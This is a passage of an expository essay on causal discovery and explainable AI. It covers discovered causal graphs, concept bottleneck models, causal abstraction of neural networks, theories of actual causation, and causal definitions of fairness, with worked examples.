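2. Predict the later symptoms from how ill the patient is, and keep the part that this prediction misses.
3. Measure how the leftover symptoms change with the leftover dose.

The leftover dose is N₂ and the leftover symptoms are −N₂ + N₃, so each additional unit of the drug reduces the symptoms by 1, which is its true effect. The two predictive models can be as complicated as necessary, because the user only needs to read the final number. But the analyst has to know beforehand that illness is a confounder and that no other confounder has been left out.

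### Discovered graphs as explanations

*Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) applies FCI, a causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden causes, to records of 891 passengers on the Titanic. The usual independence test works only on numbers, so a categorical variable such as ticket class has to be turned into yes-or-no columns. The three columns for first, second and third class always add up to 1, and this redundancy makes the test fail. The paper's "dual-encoding" method therefore runs FCI twice, leaving out the first category in one run and the last category in the other, and merges the two graphs.

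They call the merging a majority vote, but an edge stays in the graph if either run finds it. They also ruled out edges from survival to the other variables, which makes sense because a passenger's survival could not have changed the fare. In the resulting graph, sex affects survival directly, and ticket class affects it partly through the fare.

To check the graph, they compared it with a decision tree and with SHAP values for another model. Sex, class and age were the most important features in all three. But agreement with SHAP is weak evidence that the graph's arrows are causal, and a causal method that always agreed with SHAP would add little.

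In later work, Salgado and colleagues turned such graphs into arguments for and against an outcome. Each feature value, such as "male" or "third class", is an argument that supports or attacks another depending on whether the two are positively or negatively correlated. The program looks for sets of arguments that contain no conflict, can counter every attack from outside the set, and settle as many of the remaining arguments as possible.

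For the Titanic, one such set describes a male third-class passenger who paid a very low fare and died, and another describes a female first-class passenger who paid a higher fare and survived. But both sets also include being younger than six and a half, boarding at the same port, and having family on board. The paper's written explanation leaves out these shared features. Being a young child cannot explain why one passenger died and the other survived, because it is in both sets.

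The method also doesn't use a predictive model. FCI was run on the passengers' records, including whether they actually survived, so the graph would be the same whichever model someone later trained on these data. The graph provides hypotheses about who survived, but it cannot show why a particular model predicted that a passenger would die.

### How one wrong arrow changes an explanation

A simplified version of the factory shows how an error in the graph reaches the user. Suppose a batch uses 100 + 2 × size kilowatt-hours of energy, and managers assign one worker for every 10 units, with very little variation. The true graph is personnel ← size → energy, but a discovery algorithm reverses the first arrow and returns personnel → size → energy. The table shows what each graph implies for a batch of 300 units with 30 workers.

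| Question | True graph | One arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|
| How much energy does the batch use? | 700 | 700 |
| How much would it use with 200 units? | 500 | 500 |
| How many workers would it have with 200 units? | 20 | 30 |
| How much energy would it use with 20 workers? | 700 | 500 |

Both graphs have the same correct equation for energy, and their predictions of energy use are equally accurate. But the wrong graph's equation for batch size mistakenly includes personnel, so a manager who consults that graph will conclude that removing ten workers saves 200 kilowatt-hours.

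Collecting more records would not help, because the two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class. An honest explanation would give the saving from removing ten workers as either 0 or 200 kilowatt-hours, depending on the direction of an arrow that can't be determined from the data. Someone who knows how the factory assigns its workers could settle the direction immediately. Explanations in terms of concepts also need a reliable graph of how the concepts affect each other, according to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025).

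This also happens with real data. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (Hou, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) applied two discovery methods to the records of 7,333 men, about two thirds of whom had heart failure. A version of NOTEARS that allows curved relations ranked age as the strongest cause of heart failure. A version of LiNGAM ranked age as the strongest effect, which is impossible because heart failure cannot change a person's age. Of the 22 variables that appear in both graphs, nine are causes of heart failure in one and effects in the other.

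Hou and colleagues conclude that the NOTEARS version is more reliable because it agrees with medical knowledge about age. But age is an easy case, and an analyst could have forbidden arrows into age in either method. Blood glucose also switched from cause to effect, and someone reading the graph would find it much harder to tell which is right.

The researchers' handling of the diagnosis is another problem. Both methods need a continuous outcome, so the researchers replaced the diagnosis with a neural network's score and removed the patients the network had misclassified. Because the network computed this score from the same clinical variables, any arrow between a variable and the score should point towards the score. Yet one method drew 11 arrows from the score to a variable, and the other drew 17. These arrows are wrong as claims about the score, and they may also be wrong about the disease.

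The study also shows why a list of important features cannot replace a causal graph. In the NOTEARS version, the features' importance in a predictive model had a rank correlation with their causal strength of 0.89 among the supposed causes and 0.90 among the supposed effects. Even if the graph were right, you could not tell from a feature's importance whether it was a cause or an effect.

### Concepts between an image and a prediction

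The pixels of an image are not suitable variables for a causal graph, so a concept bottleneck model first uses a neural network to estimate concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly. A simpler formula then predicts the outcome from these concepts. The user can see the concepts and correct any that are wrong.

In the usual concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds directly into the prediction. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues point out in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that this can mislead people. If a model predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a reader may think that suppressing the cough would reduce the risk of cancer.

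They arrange the concepts in a causal graph instead. GES, one of the search methods described earlier, finds the equivalence class from data. A language model with access to relevant documents is then asked about each undecided edge ten times, and its most frequent answer determines whether the edge is given a direction or removed. Other pretrained models can list or label the concepts if nobody has done so. Each concept is a weighted sum of its direct causes.

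To test the graphs, they simulated 10,000 records from each of five published networks. The table shows how many edges were wrong.

| Network | True arrows | Every concept points to the outcome | GES alone | GES and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (signalling proteins) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
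| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The discovered graphs are much better than the usual design. The language model helped most with the two smallest networks, but all five networks have been public for years, and language models can reproduce some old graphs from memory, so it might help less on a new subject. On the largest network, 22 edges were still wrong, and a user couldn't tell which ones from the graph.

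Across nine datasets, the causal model's accuracy was within about three percentage points of an ordinary neural network's. De Felice and colleagues also found that the model predicted about as well with the discovered graph as with the true one, which they present as support for the discovered graph. But if a graph with wrong arrows predicts as well as the true graph, accuracy cannot be used to check the arrows.

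Another test used images of handwritten digits. All odd digits were green in training, and all even digits were green in the test. Every model failed without help, including the causal one, because the network that processes the image had learned to rely on colour. When the researchers supplied the correct digit, the causal model reached about 90% accuracy and improved more than any other. Its graph had no arrow from colour to odd or even. GES had drawn that arrow because the two were correlated in training, but the language model removed it, so the improvement came from outside knowledge rather than from causal discovery.

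A graph also lets a user block an influence. In an invented hiring task with photographs of faces, attractiveness affects whether a manager considers a person qualified, which affects whether the person should be hired. When the researchers fixed "qualified", changing "attractive" had no effect on the causal model's hiring decision, but it still had effects of 12% to 22% in three versions of the usual design. The causal model showed no effect because its graph has no other path from "attractive" to the hiring decision.

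However, another neural network sets this model's weights anew for each image, so information can reach the prediction without passing through a concept. De Felice and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model stays accurate when important concepts are missing. When they removed some concepts from the Asia data, the causal model was still right in 70.8% of cases, compared with 56.0% for a simple concept bottleneck. But the hiring model's weights could therefore still reflect how attractive a person looks in the photograph. The test would not have detected this, because it changed only the named concept, not the photograph.

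### Is a correction an intervention?

De Felice and colleagues treat a user's correction of a concept as an intervention, so the correction changes only the concepts downstream. This is right when the user asks what would happen if somebody changed that concept. But a doctor who corrects "no cough" to "cough" is usually reporting something about the patient, and that information should also change what the model predicts about the causes of coughing.

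In the earlier clinic example, the correction should raise the probability of lung cancer from 10% to 27% if it counts as an observation, but leave the probability at 10% if it counts as an intervention, since making people cough does not give them cancer. A model built around a causal graph can do both calculations, but the software must be set to run the one the user wants.

*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) converts a graph of concepts into a network of sums and products that calculates the effects of interventions exactly. The results are exact only in the sense that they follow correctly from the graph.

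The accuracy of concept-based models also depends on their list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested such models on simulated images of robots. Correcting concepts made most of the models more accurate when the list was good, but could make them less accurate when software had compiled the list. When the list left out the shape of the robots' feet, three models could in principle have recovered it from the image, but none of them did better than an ordinary neural network, even after perfect corrections to the listed concepts.

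### Finding the variables themselves

Causal representation learning tries to discover the variables as well as the arrows between them. A program receives only images or text and searches for a small set of hidden variables that produced them. This would avoid the need for a list of concepts, but the hidden variables cannot be recovered without further assumptions or experiments.

Suppose every image in a collection depends on two hidden variables, the size of a patient's heart, z₁, and the patient's position, z₂. Both are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define

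u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u and v are also independent and normally distributed, with the same average and variance. Since z₁ and z₂ can be calculated from u and v, a program can reproduce every image equally well from either pair. More images won't show which pair is real, but an explanation in terms of u would mix the heart with the way the patient was standing.

Assuming that the variables are not normally distributed does not solve the problem if the images can depend on them in any way, because a program could stretch and compress the scale of each variable until it is normally distributed and then mix the two in the same way. Restricting how the variables can combine does help, much as LiNGAM's assumption of linear effects does for measured variables.

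Experiments can help as well. If somebody photographs the same patients twice and changes only their position, z₂ changes and z₁ does not, while both u and v change. A program that searches for variables that change one at a time across experiments will therefore select z₁ and z₂. Labels are another solution, and concept bottlenecks rely on them. But finding the right variables is not enough to explain a prediction. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can represent a concept correctly without using it to produce its output.

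### Experiments inside a trained network

Researchers can experiment on a trained network's internal values as well as its inputs. They can set any internal value to whatever they like and rerun the network. This takes little compute, and the intervention is exact and has no hidden confounders. A large network has too many internal values for anyone to follow, so researchers look for a smaller causal model that behaves the same way.

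Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction to neural networks in 2021. As Buijsman describes it, researchers first propose a simple causal model of how the network does a task. They then link each variable in this model to a part of the network. Finally, they intervene on both the model and the network and check whether the effects match.

One example is Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was asked to say "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts. If the range is $2 to $5, a simple causal model has one variable for "at least $2" and one for "at most $5", and the answer is "yes" if both are true. For a price of $6, only the first is true. Researchers can run the network on $3.50, copy the part linked to "at most $5", and insert it into the run with $6. The simple model predicts that the answer will change from "no" to "yes". Buijsman reports that in a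 2023 study, simple models like this captured Alpaca's behaviour in 85% of test cases and also worked for other price ranges.

A good match does not guarantee that the explanation is the only one. Imagine a program that approves every loan applicant with savings. One internal part records whether the applicant is married. Another records whether exactly one of "married" and "has savings" is true. The program compares the two parts to work out whether the applicant has savings. At least two explanations pass every test:

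- **The program uses marital status.** If a researcher changes the first part and leaves the second alone, the decision changes exactly as this explanation predicts.
- **The program only uses savings.** Taken together, the two parts record whether the applicant has savings. If a researcher replaces both with the values from another applicant, the decision is always the one for that applicant's savings.

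More than one explanation of how the program works internally is defensible, and the explanations differ in which parts of the program they link to which variables. An applicant who fears discrimination needs a simpler experiment, which is to change "married" in the application and leave everything else alone. The decision never changes, so marital status does not affect it, whichever explanation we accept.

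Discovery algorithms can also suggest which parts of a model influence each other. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) applies a method like NOTEARS to 64 features inside a language model. To test the resulting graph, it switches off the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and compares the effect with switching off 20 random features. A larger effect would show that the features with the most outgoing arrows are influential, but most of the arrows could still be wrong.

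Rountree and colleagues build the causal link into training instead of searching for it afterwards. In their example, a program reports "has red plumage" for every picture of a cardinal, but its prediction really depends on the bird's crest. They attach a new part to an existing network, which computes a set of numbers for each concept and produces the output from these alone. Training penalises this part in three situations:

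- Changing a concept that is absent from the image affects the output.
- The concepts that are present do not produce the correct output by themselves.
- The contributions of the individual concepts do not add up to their joint effect.

People have to supply the concepts and label the training examples, so the method does not discover any variables. The method explains the new part, which imitates the original network and may sometimes differ from it. Rountree and colleagues also state that they measure the effects of concepts on the model's output, not effects in the world.

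Buijsman explains why this limit applies to every explanation extracted from a predictive model. Equations extracted from a network trained on the pneumonia records would still show asthma lowering the risk of death, which would be accurate about the network but wrong about the disease. He still sees some scientific use for such equations, as candidate explanations that researchers can test by experiment.

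### Do people decide better with causal explanations?

The evidence on this question is thin and mostly indirect. *Features of Explainability* (2022) comes closest to answering it. Participants predicted a system's decisions after seeing causal explanations, counterfactual explanations or none. Causal explanations made them only marginally more accurate than no explanation. Counterfactual explanations worked slightly better, and participants preferred them. The researchers suggest that a causal explanation may draw attention to the link between a feature and a decision but, unlike a counterfactual, does not give a value that would have changed the decision.

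These causal explanations described how features led to the system's decisions, but they did not include a causal graph of the world. Predicting what a system will do is also a different task from deciding what to do oneself. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a manager with the factory graph would make better decisions.

Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that we can't assume causal explanations will help people. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), seeing an AI prediction made people's decisions more accurate, but adding an explanation had no significant further effect. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes contrasting results from earlier studies, including one in which feature-based explanations tended to make people rely too much on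 the AI when it was wrong.

Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that he did not test his equations with users, and that some people may find them hard to interpret. A suitable experiment would ask people to make a decision that depends on an intervention, such as whether to cut staff to save energy. It would compare people who see only a prediction with people who also see feature attributions or a causal graph. Some participants should get a graph with a reversed arrow, both because discovered graphs often contain such errors and because a clear diagram could make people more confident in a wrong decision.

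## What would a correct causal model leave open?

Suppose causal discovery gave us the true structural causal model of a system, with every arrow and equation. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that this is what explainable AI needs. On this view, researchers keep disagreeing about explanation methods because they have neglected the causal model that determines which explanations are correct.

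### Karimi's two theorems

The theorems concern six questions. The first two are what explains the distribution of the data and which factors generate the data. The next two are how the program turns inputs into outputs and how its internal parts work. The last two are why the program made a particular decision and why a different input would have changed it. An answer counts as "accurate and complete" if it matches what the true causal model implies.

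The sufficiency theorem states that anyone who has the true model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. It assumes no cycles and no unmeasured confounders. The necessity theorem states that anyone using a model that differs from the true one in even one equation, or in its noise distribution, will answer at least one of the six questions wrongly.

The assumption that all confounders have been measured is hard to meet in practice. If nobody recorded chronic pain, a model of sleep and depression alone may contain an effect that does not exist. The assumption matters for models learned from data. Someone with the complete true model would not need it, because that model would already account for the pain.

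A correct causal model also may not be enough for people to understand a system. The developers of a neural network know every weight, so they already have its true causal model, yet nobody can follow all its internal values. Karimi acknowledges this and adds that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until somebody translated it into familiar concepts.

Even a correct causal model may not determine what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose it implies that a quarter of the patients who survive intensive care would have died if they had stayed at home, and that nothing in the records distinguishes this quarter from the other survivors. A doctor can then tell a survivor that there is a 25% chance she would have died at home, but not whether she would have.

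The necessity theorem also assumes that any two different models yield different answers to at least one of the six questions. The theorem then follows almost immediately. A wrong model differs from the true one, so it yields a different answer to some question, and the true model's answer is correct by definition.

This assumption is not always true. Suppose that energy = 2 × size + N in one model of a factory and energy = 2 × size − N in another, where N is normally distributed noise with an average of 0. Both models imply the same predictions, intervention effects and counterfactuals for size and energy. They differ on what generates the data only if the answer has to be the equations themselves, and then it is trivial that only the true equations are correct.

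A model is also wrong if it gives a wrong answer to just one of the six questions, but that may not be the question somebody is asking. In the previous section, the factory graph with a reversed arrow still gave the right energy use for a smaller batch. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough to detect patterns or biases, and that people need more causal knowledge to intervene.

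Karimi responds to such doubts by saying that the theorems define an ideal. Statisticians likewise define the best possible classifier, which they almost never have, and treat real classifiers as approximations of it. But developers can compare two classifiers by counting their errors on new cases, without knowing the ideal one. Comparing two causal models usually takes experiments, so the causal ideal is less useful for measuring progress.

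Karimi also discusses the objection that people don't reason in structural causal models. They think about objects and forces, and wonder what would have happened without a certain object, or if a reasonable person had behaved differently. Karimi suggests adding more abstract layers to causal models, but considers this an open problem. The question about the reasonable person is particularly difficult because answering it requires a standard of reasonable behaviour as well as a list of causes.

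### Which cause is the explanation?

A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen. If 1 means present and 0 means absent, the equation is

fire = min(match, oxygen).

The two causes play the same role in the equation, since removing either would have prevented the fire. Yet almost everyone would say the match caused it.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, explain this by adding a ranking of how normal different situations are. To show that something caused the fire, we compare what happened with a situation in which that thing was absent and there was no fire. They allow this comparison only if the alternative is at least as normal as what happened. The match counts as a cause because a room with oxygen and no lit match is normal, but the oxygen does not count because a room without oxygen is very unusual. If the fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that is normally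 free of oxygen, the oxygen would count as a cause too, although the equation is the same.

Other cases also show that equations are not enough to determine what people will call a cause. In one example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start a fire. In another, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote to it. The person survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. People readily call the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but most would deny that the antidote caused the person to survive.

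"Normal" can mean common, but also permitted or proper. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, tested how rules affect people's judgements about causes. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

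The participants rated how strongly they agreed that the professor, or the assistant, had caused the problem. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose later repeated the experiment and added a version in which professors may take pens too. The table gives the average ratings that Halpern and Hitchcock report, on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). The replication used a scale from 1 to 7, so 4 has been subtracted from its results.

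| Experiment | Professor caused the problem | Assistant caused the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original, professor breaks the rule | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Replication, professor breaks the rule | 0.05 | −1.49 |
| Replication, both may take pens | −1.0 | −0.47 |

The effect was smaller in the replication, where people were on average neutral about whether the professor had caused the problem. But the assistant's rating was still about one point higher without the rule, although the assistant had done the same thing in both cases.

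Researchers disagree about what these ratings measure. *Two types of typicality* argues that when people say a person "caused" something, they usually mean something closer to "is responsible for it". If so, the participants may have agreed about the causal facts and used "cause" to assign blame. Either way, no one could have predicted their answers from the causal model alone.

Philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and David Lewis objected to singling out one cause of an event. For Mill, the real cause is the whole set of conditions that produced it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the equations in a causal model are objective and treat all causes equally. But they think people who ask what caused a particular event want a more selective answer, partly because it helps them decide what to correct.

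This matters for any software that identifies a main cause. Suppose a patient with asthma and an infection dies at home after a doctor follows a model's advice. She would have lived without the infection, without asthma, with a more sceptical doctor, or with different software. If the developers define "normal" as "common" and most doctors follow the software, the doctor's decision counts as a background condition. If they define it as what a careful doctor should do, the same decision may count as the main cause. The developers also choose which variables to include, and the software cannot identify understaffing as a cause if its graph has no variable for staffing.

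### Which causal paths are fair?

Statistical measures of fairness can conflict, and some researchers hope that causal definitions will do better. In an invented example, a company receives applications from 100 women and 100 men, and each department hires women and men at the same rate.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to sales, which hires 20% of applicants | 80 | 20 |
| Apply to engineering, which hires 60% of applicants | 20 | 80 |
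| Hired | 28 | 52 |

Suppose the true causal graph is sex → department → hired, with no direct arrow from sex to hired. Sex then affects a person's chance of being hired, but only through the choice of department.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for a person of sex a with record x,

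P(D(a′) = 1 | x, a) = P(D(a) = 1 | x, a).

Here D(a′) is the decision the person would have received if their sex had been a′ and everything that sex affects had changed accordingly. A value of 1 means hired.

The company fails this test. Women who applied to sales had a 20% chance of a job. According to the figures, 80 of the 100 women would have applied to engineering if they had been men. At most 20 of those 80 applied there anyway, so at least 60 of the 80 women who applied to sales would have switched. If the women who applied to sales had been men, their average chance of a job would have been between 50% and 60%.

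The exact figure depends on what each woman would have chosen had she been a man, which generally cannot be determined even by experiment. Kusner and colleagues accept that the untestable parts of a causal model are conjectures.

Hiding sex from the software would not help, because the department would still affect the decision. Hiding a person's sex or race can even make things worse. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and people of one race prefer red cars for unrelated reasons. An insurer that uses only the colour of the car will overcharge people of that race, but it could correct for this if it also knew their race.

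The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the protected characteristic does not affect, but often there are none. Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades, and assumed that race and sex influenced both earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They therefore used only the part of each that race and sex could not predict, which raised the typical prediction error from 0.873 to 0.918.

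A correct causal model still leaves open whether the company is unfair. Chiappa (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, proposes dividing the causal paths into fair and unfair ones and changing a person's sex only along the unfair paths. Her example is the University of California at Berkeley, which in the 1970s rejected a larger share of women than men because women more often applied to competitive departments. She considers this influence of sex "not unfair". If we judge the company the same way, we change an applicant's sex but not the department. The applicant's chance of a job stays the same, so the company passes.

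The graph and the data are the same under both definitions. Someone who thinks the women chose freely will accept the path through the department. Someone else may object that the company advertised its engineering jobs mainly to men, or that women avoid engineering because of how schools treated them. Researchers could add advertising and schooling to the graph and measure how much of the effect passes through each. They would still have to judge whether an employer should make up for a difference that began at school.

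### Can sex or race be a cause?

Both definitions assume that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a person's sex or race had been different. The statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation" expresses a common doubt about this. Nobody can assign a person's race in an experiment, and it is unclear what else would change with it. If a woman had been born male, she might have had different friends, hobbies and schooling. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we first have to choose which alternative worlds to consider, and what makes one close to ours.

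One response is to study how others perceive a person. Researchers can send employers applications that are identical except for the name, which is a real intervention. In the company above, this would show whether managers treat men and women differently within a department. It would not show why women apply to sales, because each application already specifies the department.

Kusner and colleagues defend the broader claim. They treat "changing a person's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make all of them together. They think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because a claim of unfair treatment depends on a plausible causal chain from these characteristics to the outcome. This is a good reason not to dismiss causal claims about race and sex, but the definition of fairness then depends on which changes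 the shorthand includes.

### What fairness rules lead to

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated admissions at a college that follows causal definitions of fairness. The 100,000 applicants came from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities, and the college saw only each applicant's race and test score. For each definition they tested, another policy would have produced more graduates and also admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

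Under counterfactual fairness, the college even had to hold a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission. Suppose some applicants have the highest chance. The definition requires this to equal the average chance they would have had as members of the other group. If they could have had any test score as members of that group, the average includes the chances of everyone in it. The average can equal the highest chance only if everyone in that group has the highest chance. By the same reasoning, everyone in the first group must have it too.

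The argument fails if belonging to the other group would change every applicant's score by the same amount. The college could then satisfy the definition by using a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. Kusner and colleagues make this kind of assumption in the model of law students described above. Whether counterfactual fairness leads to a lottery or to two cut-offs therefore depends on equations that data often cannot determine.

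Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, most of these definitions almost always lead to policies that are worse for everyone who values both graduation and diversity. This is a strong argument against using the definitions to pursue those goals. It is weaker against someone who thinks race should not influence a decision even if the results are worse.

### What causal knowledge adds to a value judgement

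People can instead state what they value and use a causal model to find out which policy achieves it. In the simulation, the value of admitting an applicant is

P(graduates if admitted) + λ,

where the bonus λ applies only to the disadvantaged group. With λ = 1/4, the college treats admitting a student from this group as worth as much as a 25-point increase in the probability of graduation. The causal model supplies the probability, but the college has to choose λ.

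A college also has to decide whether to count only its own graduates or people who graduate elsewhere too. Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of graduating if admitted and an 85% chance of graduating elsewhere if rejected. For another applicant, the figures are 60% and 20%. A college that wants many graduates of its own will prefer the first applicant, while one that wants more people to graduate overall will prefer the second, because admission raises that applicant's chance by 40 points instead of 5.

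Causal knowledge can also change how a hospital applies the costs of errors. The earlier cut-off formula compared a predicted risk with these costs. If the hospital knows each patient's risk of death at home and in hospital, it can compare the costs with what a bed would achieve:

(risk at home − risk in hospital) × cost of a death > cost of a bed.

Suppose one patient's risk of death is 20% at home and 18% in hospital, and another's is 6% at home and 1% in hospital. A model that only predicts risk would rank the first patient higher. But 100 beds for patients like the first would prevent two deaths, and 100 beds for patients like the second would prevent five. A hospital willing to use up to 30 beds to prevent one death would admit only the second patient, because preventing one death takes 20 beds for patients like the second and 50 for patients like the first. If the hospital believes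 that the sickest patients have the strongest claim to care, it might still admit the first. It would know from the causal model that this choice leads to three more deaths per 100 beds than admitting patients like the second.

Values also affect when people should accept a causal model as correct. Sullivan compares a neural network that detects skin cancer in photographs with one meant to detect a person's sexual orientation from their face. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The researchers behind the second network wanted to support a theory about how hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. People have used similar claims about faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world. Sullivan concludes that scientists need stronger evidence before they accept such a theory, because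 wrongly accepting it could do so much harm.
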